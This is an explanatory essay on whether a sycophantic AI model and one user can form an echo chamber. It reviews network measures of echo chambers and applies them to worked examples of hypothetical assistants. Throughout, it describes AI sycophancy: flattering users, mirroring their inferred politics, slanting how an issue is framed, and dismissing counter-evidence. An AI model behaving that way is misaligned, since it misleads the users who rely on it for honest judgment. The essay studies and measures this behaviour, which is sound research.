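# Sycophantic chatbots and echo chambers: whether one user and one assistant can form one, and how to measure it

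## What an echo chamber is and what a sycophantic assistant does

An echo chamber is a setting in which opinions are polarized and people mostly interact with others who share their views. The term spread after 2008, when Kathleen Hall Jamieson and Joseph Cappella published a book on conservative media in the United States. Researchers have since applied it mainly to social networks such as Facebook and Twitter, and more recently writers have begun applying it to chatbots. Assistants built on large language models, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, often agree with or flatter users more than the facts or the situation warrant, which researchers call sycophancy. Someone who discusses politics with such an assistant every evening may hear little except their own views rephrased. Whether the user and the assistant form an echo chamber depends on the definition, and researchers use the term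 in at least three ways.

### Polarization and homophily

Network researchers define an echo chamber as the coexistence of opinion polarization on a controversial topic and homophily, the preference for interacting with like-minded peers (Cinelli, De Francisci Morales and colleagues, 2020, *Echo Chambers on Social Media*). The paper gives each user a leaning between −1 and +1, the average leaning of what that user posts or endorses. A population is polarized when those leanings form two well-separated peaks, one on each side of neutral. Homophily is present when people with similar leanings interact more often than chance would produce.

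Cinelli and colleagues want polarization and homophily quantified independently, because either can occur alone. Suppose eight people have opinions on a new tax, four at −0.8 and four at +0.8. If each talks equally often with all seven others, three in seven conversations are with someone of the same opinion, as random mixing would produce. The group is polarized but shows no homophily. If the eight are instead spread evenly from −0.7 to +0.7, in steps of 0.2, and each talks only with the people next to them on the scale, conversation partners are 0.2 apart, against an average of 0.6 for pairs picked at random. This group shows strong homophily but has no camps. An echo chamber needs both, as when there are four people at each pole who talk only among themselves.

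Cinelli and colleagues found two groups with opposite leanings and like-minded contacts on both Facebook and Twitter. Reddit users formed a single community that leaned left, and users of Gab, a platform that attracted the American alt-right, formed a single community that leaned right. Gab users mostly met people who agreed with them, but Gab did not count as an echo chamber because it had no opposing camp. That result depends on which population a researcher chooses, since Gab and Reddit users studied together would form two camps that seldom meet. The choice also matters for chatbots, because one user has no opposing camp, but a million users of the same assistant may well include two camps.

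Polarization is a property of populations. *Opinion dynamics* (Starnini, Baumann and colleagues, 2026), a review of mathematical models of opinion change, lists it among the phenomena that researchers cannot assess for an individual alone. The review also separates polarization from extremeness, the distance of opinions from neutral. A country where everyone holds the same extreme view has maximum extremeness and minimum polarization. Psychologists use "group polarization" for a group that moves together toward a more extreme position, which in the review's terms is a rise in extremeness. By the review's definition, a user whose opinion becomes more extreme over months of chatting has not polarized. That user can add to polarization only if others in the population move toward the opposite extreme.

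Paul Lazarsfeld and Robert Merton coined the word "homophily" in a 1954 essay on friendship among neighbors in a biracial American housing project, as Albrecht, Chun and Kurgan recount in *Living In/difference* (2021). According to e-flux's *Homophily* (2019), they concluded that friendships rest on shared values and beliefs as well as on shared identities. In their review of the field, *Birds of a Feather*, McPherson, Smith-Lovin and Cook (2001) adopt the resulting distinction between status homophily, which is similarity in race, age, religion, education or occupation, and value homophily, which is similarity in attitudes and beliefs. An assistant has no age, religion or occupation, so only value homophily is relevant between a user and an assistant.

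People can have many contacts who are similar to them without preferring such contacts. Protestants in the United States have many Protestant friends partly because the country has so many Protestants. McPherson and colleagues call the similarity expected from the pool of available people baseline homophily, and any similarity beyond that inbreeding homophily. In a Detroit sample, 80% of Jewish men's friendships were with other Jews. Random mixing would have produced few such friendships, so nearly all of this similarity was inbreeding homophily.

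Even the excess is only partly chosen, since schools, workplaces and clubs sort people before they pick friends. Kossinets and Watts (2009), in *Origins of Homophily in an Evolving Social Network*, give the example of high school teachers, who are disproportionately women, and investment bankers, who are disproportionately men. Even if people in these professions ignored gender when choosing which colleagues to talk to, their contacts would still be mostly of one gender. Kossinets and Watts call this "induced homophily" and reserve "choice homophily" for what individual preference adds. In the e-mail records of 30,396 people at a large American university, they found that the two reinforced each other, so that a modest preference for similar people could grow into a striking pattern as people repeatedly made new acquaintances.

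These distinctions largely apply to assistants too. If most assistants on the market lean the same way, users who lean that way will usually end up with a like-minded one even if they don't look for it. If an employer installs one assistant for all its staff, they have no choice. Selection occurs only when a user could have had a different assistant but took or kept this one because it shares their views.

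Contacts may also grow alike after they meet, through influence. Kossinets and Watts set influence aside because gender and age do not change through e-mail. McPherson and colleagues report that studies following teenagers over time in the 1970s found that friends resembled each other in school achievement and marijuana use more because they had chosen similar friends than because they had changed one another. There is no reason to expect the same balance with a chatbot, because an assistant can adjust what it says to suit the user within a single conversation, while a friend's politics shift slowly if at all.

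### Closed groups and distrusted outsiders

Other researchers define an echo chamber as a kind of group and don't require an opposing camp. In *Coherent belief and opinion propagation produces more echo chambers*, Kataoka, Euzenat and Hasebe (2026) require three properties: the group's members hold the same or very close opinions (homogeneity), they listen mainly to one another (segregation), and their opinions do not drift apart over time (reinforcement). This last condition is weaker than reinforcement in the more usual sense, which is a rise in the extremity or certainty of an opinion someone already holds. Even so, a coding error in calculating it made every echo-chamber figure in the researchers' earlier paper wrong, and one of six hypotheses no longer held after they corrected the error.

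A user and an assistant could meet all of these conditions on their own. The assistant's answers would have to keep matching the user's opinion, and the user would have to get most of their conversation on the topic from the assistant. The second requirement, segregation, is harder to meet. Someone who chats with an assistant about immigration for ten minutes a day, then reads a newspaper and argues with a relative, is not segregated, however agreeable the assistant is.

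In *Echo Chambers and Epistemic Bubbles* (2020), the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen objects that this approach considers who hears whom but leaves out who trusts whom. Nguyen calls a structure that merely omits relevant voices, perhaps by accident, an epistemic bubble, and defines an echo chamber as a community that creates a large gap in trust between members and outsiders. The community discredits outsiders as unreliable, malicious or dishonest and inflates the standing of insiders. Members must accept a set of core beliefs that includes the reasons for distrusting outsiders.

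Exposure to contrary evidence can burst a bubble, because its members hadn't heard the evidence before and have no prior reason to dismiss it. In an echo chamber, exposure may strengthen it instead. Nguyen imagines a cult leader who teaches that ghosts from Mars control everyone outside the group and will try to deny it. When outsiders do deny it, the leader's prediction has come true, and the followers have a new reason to trust him. Data on exposure therefore cannot settle whether echo chambers exist. Nguyen treats studies showing that liberals and conservatives visit the same news sites as evidence only against bubbles.

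By this standard, an assistant that agrees with everything produces a bubble at most. To build an echo chamber, it would have to teach the user that doctors, journalists or friends are untrustworthy because they disagree. The closest evidence comes from *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026), which found that chatbots sometimes dismissed counter-evidence. That is a step toward what Nguyen describes, but it is much less than discrediting everyone who might bring more evidence. A lone user also lacks the community that Nguyen's main account involves. Elsewhere, Nguyen allows for "personal" echo chambers, which well-meaning individuals can create for themselves in domains such as morals or aesthetics, where no test can show who is an expert. That idea fits a single user better, although it drops the malice and the social structure of the main account.

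*A Survey on Echo Chambers on Social Media* (Alatawi, Cheng and colleagues, 2021) combines a network and distrust in its definition of an echo chamber. Users interact only with opinions that support their own, and they exclude and discredit the rest. This is the hardest definition for a chatbot to meet, because it requires both a network of users and an effort to discredit outsiders.

The second part of Nguyen's argument applies to chatbots even without distrust of outsiders. Agreement is normally a reason for more confidence, but only when it adds something. Nobody should believe a headline more firmly after reading it in a second copy of the same newspaper, and someone who chooses friends because they favor the Paleo diet shouldn't treat their agreement as evidence for the diet. An assistant that repeats the user's view is like the second copy of the newspaper, and one that the user picked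 for its views is like the Paleo friends. Nguyen concedes that dependent agreement can still justify more confidence if those who agree had good reasons for doing so, so the value of an assistant's agreement depends largely on why it agrees.

### Sycophancy and warranted agreement

In ordinary English, a sycophant is someone who insincerely flatters powerful people for personal gain. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), a paper on building a questionnaire for AI sycophancy, started from similar dictionary definitions. Insincerity and self-interest are hard to establish in software, so most AI researchers define the term by what the assistant does.

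Agreement is often correct, as when a user says that the Earth is warming. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) therefore studies inappropriate agreement, which it defines as validating a claim, preference or self-assessment that called for correction, qualification or resistance. An automated grader first labels the user's claim, for instance as valid, invalid, unsupported or contested. It then rates the assistant's reply on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. An enthusiastic "yes" counts as a failure if the claim needed correcting, but as a good answer if the claim was true.

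There is a clear test for sycophancy when a question has a right answer. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) counts agreement as sycophantic when the model repeats a user's false claim but would otherwise have given a different answer, such as when it accepts the user's answer of 5 but would have answered 6 itself. Political questions seldom have a right answer. Bhattacharjee and colleagues therefore give claims that rest on faith or values a separate label, and *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) does not require a factual error. It defines an assistant as sycophantic when affirming the user compromises independent judgment or replaces a correction the assistant should have made. Warmth, politeness or genuine agreement alone do not qualify. This definition is sensible but hard to apply to a question like the right level of immigration, because observers disagree about what an independent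 judgment would be.

Echo chambers raise a different problem, because none of their definitions depends on who is right. Network measures of them give the same result whether the shared opinion is true or false. Examples are opinion coherence, which is the average closeness of opinion between interacting parties, and mutual information, which is how much the opinions received reveal about the opinions expressed. Mirroring is a useful separate term for a shift in the assistant's answers toward the views it knows or infers the user to hold, whether or not the shift is warranted. An assistant with fixed views that happen to match the user's is agreeing but not mirroring. Researchers can detect mirroring without judging who is right by asking the same question on behalf of a left-leaning and a right-leaning user and checking whether the answers differ.

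Sycophancy also takes several forms, which affect opinion differently. Suppose a user writes that the city should scrap its bus lanes because they cause congestion. The assistant may agree that bus lanes are to blame. It may praise the user for thinking about traffic more carefully than most planners. Or, without doing either, it may describe the issue from a driver's point of view, listing four drawbacks of bus lanes and one benefit, all of them accurate.

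*Sycophantic Praise* (2026) distinguishes agreement, which is whether the model adopts a position, from praise, which is how highly it rates the position or its author. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) classes slanted description separately as perspective sycophancy, which in its tests grew only when models could accurately infer the user's politics. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) measures something close to this by counting the considerations a chatbot raises, and 62% of those its standard chatbot raised favored the user's initial leaning.

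A researcher who scores only the assistant's stated position will detect agreement about bus lanes but miss praise and slanted framing. Praise may make the user more confident in their view even though it expresses no opinion on bus lanes, and slanted framing may not include any sentence that could be marked as agreement.

### Four questions

People who use the term loosely often overlook these differences. *The Granularity Gap* (2026), an audit of Google's Gemini models, describes users who have an unrealistic self-image affirmed, return for more, and find a "digital echo chamber" in the model. The audit scored the models' replies, so its account of the users is conjecture. Even if that account is right, it concerns one person's beliefs at a time. Every user's beliefs could harden in this way without the population becoming more polarized, for example if everyone became more certain of the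 same view.

It is more useful to look for each part of an echo chamber separately. The first is homophily by choice, where the user selects a like-minded assistant. This requires that the user had a choice. The second is mirroring, where the assistant starts to echo the user after contact begins, even though nobody sought a like-minded partner. Either process brings the two parties' expressed opinions close together without necessarily changing what the user believes. The third is influence, where the user's opinion becomes more extreme or more certain because of what the assistant says. The fourth is polarization, where users with opposite views move apart over time. Measuring polarization requires people who began on both sides of an issue, so one user's conversations are not enough, however long they are.

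## How network studies measure echo chambers

Most attempts to measure echo chambers use records from social networks, where researchers can see who contacts whom and estimate people's opinions from their posts. *Inside the Echo Chamber* (Balsamo, Gelardi and colleagues, 2019) did this weekly for the impeachment of Dilma Rousseff, Brazil's president until the Senate removed her in August 2016. Researchers could apply two of the paper's measures, opinion coherence and mutual information, to conversations with a chatbot, but it helps to understand first what they mean among people.

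### The Brazilian tweets

*Quantifying echo chamber effects in information spreading over political communication networks* (Cota, Ferreira and colleagues, 2019) used tweets collected from March to December 2016 that contained any of 323 keywords about the impeachment. The team kept only tweets that mentioned another user and included a hashtag they could classify, which left 285,670 users and 2,066,042 mentions.

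Four volunteers classified the most common hashtags, and the team dropped any that fewer than three of them agreed on. The pro-impeachment hashtag ForaDilma ("Dilma out") scored −1, and the anti-impeachment hashtag NaoVaiTerGolpe ("there will be no coup") scored +1. Hashtags that both sides used scored 0.

Balsamo and colleagues divided the tweets into 43 weeks and built a directed network for each. An arrow runs from one user to another if the first mentioned the second that week, and its weight is the number of mentions. A user's opinion for the week is the average score of the hashtags they used. Someone who posted three tweets against impeachment and one neutral tweet, each with a single hashtag, has an opinion score of +0.75.

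Hashtags are a rough guide to opinion. A user can score 0 by using only neutral hashtags or by using one from each side on different days, and neither kind of user necessarily holds a moderate view. A supporter of impeachment who attaches NaoVaiTerGolpe to a joke about Rousseff's defenders counts as a defender. Cota and colleagues acknowledge that people hijack hashtags in this way, but their results held when they changed which hashtags they treated as neutral.

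### Opinion coherence

Opinion coherence is the average closeness of opinion between people in contact, weighted by how often they are in contact. For week t, Balsamo and colleagues define it as

C(t) = (1/W(t)) Σ wᵢⱼ(t) · f(|xᵢ(t) − xⱼ(t)|), with f(d) = e^(−d)

Here wᵢⱼ(t) is the number of times user i mentioned user j that week, W(t) is the total number of mentions, and xᵢ(t) and xⱼ(t) are the two users' opinions. The function f converts the distance between two opinions into a closeness score. Two people with identical opinions score 1, and two at opposite ends of the scale, 2 apart, score e^(−2), or about 0.14. Coherence therefore lies between 0.14 and 1. The exponential is a convention, and any function that falls with distance would work, so coherence values are not comparable between studies that use different functions.

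Suppose Ana and Bruno oppose impeachment (+1), and Carla and Diego support it (−1). In one week Ana mentions Bruno four times, Carla mentions Diego four times, and Ana mentions Carla twice. The eight mentions between people who agree count as 1 each, and the two between people who disagree count as 0.135 each, so coherence is (8 × 1 + 2 × 0.135) / 10, or 0.83. If only five of ten mentions in a later week are between people who agree, coherence falls to 0.57.

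Whether 0.83 is high depends on what chance would produce. If someone dealt the same four opinions out to the four people at random, any two of them would agree one time in three, and coherence would average 0.42. This is the idea of a null model, an altered version of the data that shows what value to expect if some feature of it were absent. Balsamo and colleagues used three null models:

- **Shuffled opinions.** They reassigned each week's opinions at random among that week's users, 100 times over. Real coherence was far more than one standard deviation from the shuffled values, so people were in contact with like-minded users more than chance would produce.
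- **Average interactions.** They replaced the number of mentions between two users in a given week with that pair's average over the whole period. Coherence did not change significantly.
- **Average opinions.** They replaced each user's opinion in a given week with that user's average over the whole period. Again coherence did not change significantly.

Balsamo and colleagues conclude from the two averaging tests that both interactions and opinions were fairly stable, and say that researchers who lack weekly data on either can use averages instead. But some of the match between average and weekly values may be automatic. Someone who tweeted in only one week has an average opinion identical to that week's opinion, and users in this data set sent an average of only about seven mentions each in 43 weeks.

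### Why coherence fell

Coherence declined over the period, and Balsamo and colleagues attribute this to growing contact between opponents. To check, they followed eight popular hashtags. The people who sent each hashtag stayed firmly on one side, while the average opinion of those who received it started on the same side and moved toward the middle over the weeks. This happened with both sides' hashtags, and the team concludes that messages that had stayed within one camp were now reaching the other.

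That is a plausible reading, but the number of active users also dropped sharply after the first nine weeks. If people who mostly chatted with allies lost interest, while those who enjoyed arguing with opponents kept tweeting, coherence would fall even if nobody changed whom they talked to. The hashtag data have the same weakness. They also don't show whether a hashtag reached more opponents or more people with no clear position, since either would pull the receivers' average toward the middle.

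Coherence also depends on the relative sizes of the camps. When everyone mixes at random, it is 0.84 if 90% of users are on one side and 0.57 if the camps are equal. A fall from 0.84 to 0.57 between two weeks would look like an echo chamber breaking up, although neither week had one. The gap between each week's coherence and its shuffled value is therefore a better guide than coherence alone.

### The opinions of a person's contacts

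A simpler approach is to compare each person's opinion with the average opinion of their contacts. Cinelli and colleagues plotted one against the other for users of four platforms, counting each contact once no matter how often the two people interacted. Facebook and Twitter each had two dense clusters, one for each opposing camp, while Reddit and Gab each had one cluster, made up of a single community.

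Cota and colleagues had already used this measure on the Brazilian tweets. A user's position had a correlation of 0.89 with the average position of the people they mentioned and 0.80 with the tweets they received, where 1 would be a perfect match. These figures cover 14,813 fairly active users from the core of the network, where chains of mentions connected every user to every other in both directions. The team used only this core partly to exclude automated accounts, which mention people far more often than people mention them.

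The two sides differed in ways that a single correlation doesn't show. Opponents of impeachment were concentrated at one extreme and mostly in contact with others there. Supporters ranged from moderate to extreme and exchanged more messages with people who disagreed with them. Cota and colleagues suggest that opponents came from a narrower political base, Rousseff's Workers' Party and small left-wing parties, while supporters included the center and the right.

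A high correlation also does not show that camps exist. In the earlier example of eight people spread evenly along the scale, each talking only to those next to them, the correlation is 0.99, higher than in Brazil. This is why Cinelli and colleagues look at the whole plot, where two camps appear as two clusters and an even spread as one long band.

Both teams also simulated how a message would travel through their networks if each person who received it had some chance of passing it on. On Facebook and Twitter, messages mostly reached people who leaned the same way as the sender. On Reddit and Gab, the audience's leaning did not depend on the sender's. In Brazil, moderate supporters of impeachment reached audiences that were more politically mixed than those its opponents reached, and up to four times as large. These simulations measure how an echo chamber would affect the spread of information,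 which neither coherence nor a correlation measures.

### Mutual information

The remaining measure in Balsamo and colleagues' paper is mutual information, which the abstract calls "mutual entropy". It is a standard quantity from information theory, and it measures how much knowing the opinions a person receives tells us about the opinions that person expresses. For each week the formula is

MI(t) = Σ pₜ(x, y) · ln [ pₜ(x, y) / (pₜ(x) pₜ(y)) ]

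The sum runs over every combination of an expressed opinion x and a received opinion y. pₜ(x, y) is the share of users with that combination, while pₜ(x) and pₜ(y) are the shares with each opinion separately. If the opinions people express are independent of those they receive, pₜ(x, y) equals pₜ(x) times pₜ(y), so every logarithm is zero and the total is zero. The calculation includes only users who both sent and received an opinion that week.

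In a hypothetical network of a thousand people, half for impeachment and half against, each person sends one tweet and receives one. If everyone receives a tweet they agree with, mutual information is ln 2, or about 0.69, the maximum for two equally common opinions. It is 0.19 if 80% do, and zero if half do, as expected by chance.

Balsamo and colleagues shuffled who interacted with whom and found that, in every week of the Brazilian data, mutual information between the opinions users sent and received was significantly higher in the real data than its average in the shuffled data. They do not compare weeks, because mutual information depends on sample size and the number of users who both sent and received tweets varied greatly. Small samples inflate it. For example, if four people express four different opinions and receive four different opinions, each opinion expressed goes with exactly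 one opinion received, so mutual information is ln 4, or 1.39, however one rearranges who received what. The data therefore show that sent and received opinions were related each week, but not whether that relationship grew stronger or weaker.

### Attacks, consensus and direction

The measures can give very different results for the same population. The table extends the example of a thousand people, who express opinions of −1 or +1 and each send and receive one tweet.

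| Population | Coherence | Coherence after shuffling | Correlation of sent and received opinions | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two equal camps, 80% of tweets go to allies | 0.83 | 0.57 | 0.6 | 0.19 |
| Two equal camps, 80% of tweets go to opponents | 0.31 | 0.57 | −0.6 | 0.19 |
| Everyone holds the same opinion | 1.00 | 1.00 | undefined | 0 |

Mutual information is the same whether people mostly hear from allies or mostly from opponents, because in both cases what someone receives predicts what they express. A high value is therefore evidence of an echo chamber only if coherence or the correlation confirms that the opinions match.

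Coherence distinguishes allies from opponents, but it doesn't measure what people say to each other. A tweet with the hashtag ForaDilma that mentions one of Rousseff's defenders counts as contact between the camps whether it invites discussion or is an insult. Cota and colleagues excluded retweets because they require no writing and don't address anyone in particular. They add that a retweet generally implies endorsement, whereas opponents can easily mention each other. This makes the separation they found more convincing, since mentions stayed mostly within camps even though opponents could use them too. By the same reasoning, a rise in mentions between the camps is weaker evidence that the echo chambers were breaking up. If Nguyen is right that echo chambers depend on distrust of outsiders, hostile tweets from the other side could even strengthen them.

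Coherence is also high wherever people agree, even without an opposing camp. It equals 1 in a population with a single opinion. If opinions vary slightly around neutral, from −0.1 to +0.1, it still can't fall below 0.82, about the same as in the polarized population in the table's first row. Comparing coherence with its shuffled value partly solves this problem, because shuffling makes no difference where everyone agrees. But the eight people spread evenly along the scale would still score above their shuffled value, so researchers also need to check whether the distribution of opinions has two peaks. Balsamo and colleagues found two peaks in every week.

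Finally, swapping x and y in the formula for mutual information doesn't change the result, so the measure can't show whether people's opinions follow the ones they receive or whether they receive certain opinions because of what they already think.

### Why agreement is not evidence of influence

Balsamo and colleagues nevertheless treat mutual information as a measure of social contagion, or influence, and conclude that the tweets people received affected their opinions. The data do not support this. In the example in the table's first row, nobody changes their mind, yet mutual information is 0.19 because people mostly tweet at those who already agree with them.

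*Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies* (Shalizi and Thomas, 2010) illustrates this general problem with two friends, Ian and Joey, who both jump off a bridge. Joey's example may have inspired Ian. They may have become friends because they both like jumping off bridges, or because they both like roller coasters, and the same taste for thrills leads them to jump. Or they may both have been on the Tacoma Narrows Bridge in November 1940 as it was collapsing. Stopping Joey would help stop Ian only if some form of contagion was involved, but an observer sees the same two jumps in each case.

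Joey jumping first does not show that he influenced Ian. Joey's jump is a sign that he likes thrills and, because friends tend to be alike, that Ian does too. People who like thrills are more likely to jump, so Joey's past behavior predicts Ian's future behavior even if Joey has no effect on Ian. Shalizi and Thomas prove that when an unrecorded trait affects both whom people befriend and what they do, observational data cannot separate influence from selection without further strong assumptions. Controlling for Ian's own past behavior does not remove the problem.

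They also simulated 400 people whose outcomes depended on a hidden trait of their own and never on anyone else's. People with similar traits were more likely to become acquainted, and each person then named one acquaintance as a friend. Because friends had no effect on outcomes, a standard statistical model's estimates of that effect should have fallen above and below zero about equally often, but the estimate was below zero in 4,010 of 5,000 runs.

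Other researchers had proposed a check based on one-sided friendships. If Ian names Joey as a friend but Joey does not name Ian, influence should run mainly from Joey to Ian, while a shared trait should work equally in both directions. In about 77% of the simulated runs, the two directions differed as the check expects under influence, even though the simulation included none.

The Brazilian data are open to the same objection. Loyalty to the Workers' Party would lead someone to tweet against impeachment and also to exchange tweets with other party loyalists. News events could move many people at once, as the collapsing bridge did. Balsamo and colleagues' comparison with shuffled interactions rules out chance but not selection, because shuffling removes the effects of selection as well as those of influence. Their calculation also lacks the advantage of time order, because it relates opinions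 that people sent and received in the same week.

The study's own results also suggest that tweets had little influence on the people who received them. Replacing each person's weekly opinion with a long-run average made no significant difference to coherence, and users of the most popular hashtags stayed on one side throughout. If opinions hardly changed, the tweets can't have changed them much, although they may have kept people from wavering. A more likely explanation is that people talked mostly to those who already agreed with them.

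None of the ways around the problem is easy. Researchers can try to measure every trait that affects both friendship and behavior, which Shalizi and Thomas call Utopian. They can also split a population into random halves many times and test whether one half's past predicts the other half's future, but this may rarely detect anything. Grouping people by the communities they belong to usually removes only part of the confounding. An experiment is more reliable because the researcher decides who hears what, so people's existing views don't affect what reaches them.

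### How results depend on the method

*A systematic review of echo chamber research* (Hartmann, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examined 129 studies and found that much of the disagreement about echo chambers comes from how researchers measure them. Studies that measured homophily or used other computational methods often found echo chambers, while surveys and studies of the content people see often did not. Hartmann and colleagues also point to differences between countries, political systems and platforms.

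Counting the studies for and against is therefore a poor way to judge how common echo chambers are, because the count depends on the mix of methods. Both kinds of study may also be right about the same people. A network study of the Brazilian tweets covers only people who cared enough about the impeachment to tweet at someone, and only what reached them on Twitter. Cota and colleagues note that traditional media in Brazil mostly broadcast material favorable to impeachment. Rousseff's defenders were the more closed group on Twitter, but a survey of all their news sources would probably have found that they often met the other side's arguments.

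Results can also depend on what counts as a contact. Cinelli and colleagues linked Twitter users when one followed the other, Facebook users when both had commented on the same post, and Reddit users when one replied to the other. People often reply to disagree, so some of the contrast between Facebook and Reddit may come from the type of link. The type of link is unlikely to explain all of it, because Gab users were linked in the same way as Facebook users and still formed a single community. On Reddit's politics forum, the team could estimate the leanings of only the 15% of users who had posted links to news sites with a known political slant.

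In *JECHO*, Safarpoor Dehkordi, Bonchi and colleagues (2026) note that echo chambers have no universally accepted mathematical definition, and they propose one with three conditions. A group's members must hold similar opinions, their average opinion must be far from the whole population's, and the group must have few outgoing links relative to internal ones. A group with 100 internal links and 20 outgoing ones scores 0.2 on isolation, where a lower score means more isolated. A small extreme group in a moderate population could meet all three conditions without an opposing camp, so it would count as an echo chamber under this definition but not under Cinelli and colleagues'.

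None of these conditions involves change over time. Kataoka and colleagues observe that existing measures barely consider reinforcement, which they define weakly, as members' opinions not drifting apart. Cota and colleagues averaged each user's position over nine months and left the study of how it changes to future research. Balsamo and colleagues calculated opinions weekly, but used them to describe the whole network, not to test whether users with like-minded contacts became more extreme than users with mixed ones.

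## What the measures show when one party is a chatbot

Balsamo and colleagues designed opinion coherence and mutual information for people who tweet at one another. Researchers could calculate both for conversations with a chatbot, but the results would mean something different because a mirroring assistant takes its opinion from the user. Two opponents of Rousseff's impeachment who agree on Twitter each bring their own opinion to the exchange, but when an assistant perfectly mirrors a user, the calculation counts the user's opinion twice.

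The calculations below use imaginary users and assistants whose behavior we specify, so we can see where the measures are misleading.

### From conversations to a network

Each user is a node. A tie is an exchange, meaning one message in which the user expresses a view on the topic and the assistant's reply. The tie's weight is the number of exchanges in the period.

A user's opinion is the position their messages express, on a scale from −1 to +1. The assistant's opinion is the position its replies express on the same scale, either by stating a view or by choosing points that favor one side. This definition doesn't assume that a language model believes anything, and whether it does makes no difference to an echo chamber, since users see only what the assistant writes.

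The assistant is harder to place in the network because one product talks to millions of people and may take a different position with each. Each user's version of the assistant should be its own node. Treating the whole product as one node gives badly wrong results, as the example will show.

Unlike Twitter, the resulting network consists of separate pairs, with no ties between them. On Twitter, Ana can choose whether to mention Carla, and Carla can ignore her. An assistant answers nearly every message and can't seek out a different user. If users and their assistants agree more than expected by chance, the three main explanations are that users chose an assistant that shares their views, the assistant adjusted to them, or they adopted its position.

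Researchers should calculate polarization from the users alone. Polarization doesn't depend on who interacts with whom, so leaving out the assistants loses nothing, and including them can hide the polarization. If a thousand users are split between +1 and −1 and each talks to their own neutral assistant, counting the assistants puts half of all nodes at 0, and the population appears to have a large moderate center.

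### A worked example

Suppose a thousand people ask an assistant about their city's bus lanes. Half want to keep the lanes (+1) and half want to scrap them (−1). Each person sends one message that makes their view clear and receives one reply. The table gives the results for different assistants, with mutual information in nats, the unit used with natural logarithms. The middle column gives the coherence expected by chance, if the replies were shuffled among users.

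| Assistant | Coherence | Coherence after swapping replies | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always takes the user's view (perfect mirror) | 1 | 0.568 | 0.693 |
| Takes the user's view 80% of the time, otherwise the opposite view | 0.827 | 0.568 | 0.193 |
| Always takes the opposite view | 0.135 | 0.568 | 0.693 |
| Always neutral | 0.368 | 0.368 | 0 |
| Always supports the bus lanes | 0.568 | 0.568 | 0 |
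| Always supports the bus lanes, and so do all the users | 1 | 1 | 0 |

As before, a reply that matches the user's view counts as 1 toward coherence, a neutral reply as e^(−1), or 0.368, and an opposing reply as e^(−2), or 0.135. The assistant that matches 80% of the time therefore has a coherence of 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.135, or 0.827. Each matching combination of view and reply accounts for 0.4 of users and each opposing combination for 0.1, while by chance each combination would account for 0.25. The mutual information is therefore 0.8 × ln(0.4/0.25) + 0.2 × ln(0.1/0.25), or 0.193.

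**The perfect mirror** gets the highest possible score on both measures. Every reply matches the user's view, and anyone who read a reply could tell which side the user was on. But the scores don't show how the match came about. They would be the same if two assistants had fixed, opposite views and every user had picked the one that agreed with them, or if undecided users had each been assigned one of those assistants and had adopted its view.

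**The 80% assistant** has the same scores as the earlier population in which 80% of tweets went to allies, although the 80% now comes from what the assistant writes rather than from whom people contact. The scores don't show this difference, or how the disagreement is distributed among users. The assistant might contradict every user one time in five, or it might always contradict 200 users and always agree with the other 800, who would never hear the other side from it.

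**The assistant that always disagrees** has the same mutual information as the perfect mirror, 0.693, just as tweets to opponents scored the same as tweets to allies. An assistant that agreed with supporters of the bus lanes and stayed neutral with opponents would also score 0.693.

The neutral assistant has zero mutual information because it gives everyone the same reply. Its coherence is 0.368, while an assistant that chose sides by flipping a coin would score 0.568, even though neither mirrors the user. The difference comes from the exponential in the formula, which gives a mix of perfect matches and total mismatches a higher score than a constant moderate distance. If closeness fell in a straight line from 1 to 0, both assistants would score 0.5. Comparing the raw coherence of two assistants can therefore be misleading.

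If every user favors bus lanes, an assistant that always mirrors its user's opinion and one that always favors bus lanes would produce identical logs. Likewise, if a single user's opinion never changes, a researcher can't tell from the logs whether the assistant is mirroring that user or just happens to agree, however long the conversations are.

### One assistant or a thousand

If researchers treat an assistant as one node and average everything it writes, as Balsamo and colleagues did for each Twitter user, the perfect mirror's 500 replies at +1 and 500 at −1 average to 0. Every user is then 1 away from the assistant, so coherence is 0.368. Mutual information is 0 because the assistant has only one opinion.

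These are the neutral assistant's scores. The assistant that always disagrees and the one that matches 80% of the time also average 0, so all four would look the same. Averaging works for most people because they say roughly the same thing to everyone. It fails for a mirroring assistant, which changes what it says to suit each user, like a politician who promises each audience what it wants to hear.

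Giving each user's version of the assistant its own node solves this problem but leaves a smaller one, because one version may also vary from reply to reply. Suppose every user has many exchanges with the 80% assistant, and each reply has an 80% chance of matching the user's opinion. The assistant's average opinion is about +0.6 with supporters and −0.6 with opponents. Using these averages lowers coherence from 0.827 to e^(−0.4), or 0.670. Mutual information rises from 0.193 to 0.693, the same as for a perfect mirror, because the averages separate the two camps completely.

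The averages correctly show which way the assistant leans with each user, but they hide that one reply in five disagrees. They also make mutual information depend on how much people chat. It is 0.193 when each user has one exchange and close to 0.693 when each has hundreds, so the assistant would seem to mirror heavy users more faithfully than occasional users even if it treated everyone alike. Calculating both measures from individual exchanges avoids this.

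### Swapping replies between users

Balsamo and colleagues shuffled opinions among users to find out what chance would produce. The equivalent for a chatbot is to keep each user's opinions fixed and pair the user with a reply the assistant wrote to someone else on the same topic. This null model keeps the overall mix of replies and breaks only the connection between users and their own replies.

For the perfect mirror, half of the swapped replies match the user and half oppose them, so chance coherence is (1 + 0.135) / 2, or 0.568. Actual coherence is 0.432 above chance for the mirror, 0.259 above for the 80% assistant, and 0.432 below for the one that always disagrees. Swapping makes no difference for the other three, whose replies don't depend on the user. After swapping, mutual information is zero in every case, apart from the upward bias that small samples cause.

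Researchers who study conversational style already use similar baselines. *Divergence in Dialogue* compares real conversations between people with "chance other" sequences. *Who Accommodates Whom?* (Chen, Guan and Jeong, 2026) analyzes 1,319 English conversations between users and OpenAI's GPT-4o. It compares how often each message uses function words, such as pronouns, articles and prepositions, with how often the previous message and a random message from another conversation use them.

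GPT-4o's replies were more similar to the messages they answered than to messages from random users, by 0.068 on a scale where 1 means identical proportions of the measured words. Users' messages were more similar to the preceding reply than to random replies, by 0.037. Both figures measure similarity in style, and an assistant can match a user's pronoun use while disagreeing with their politics.

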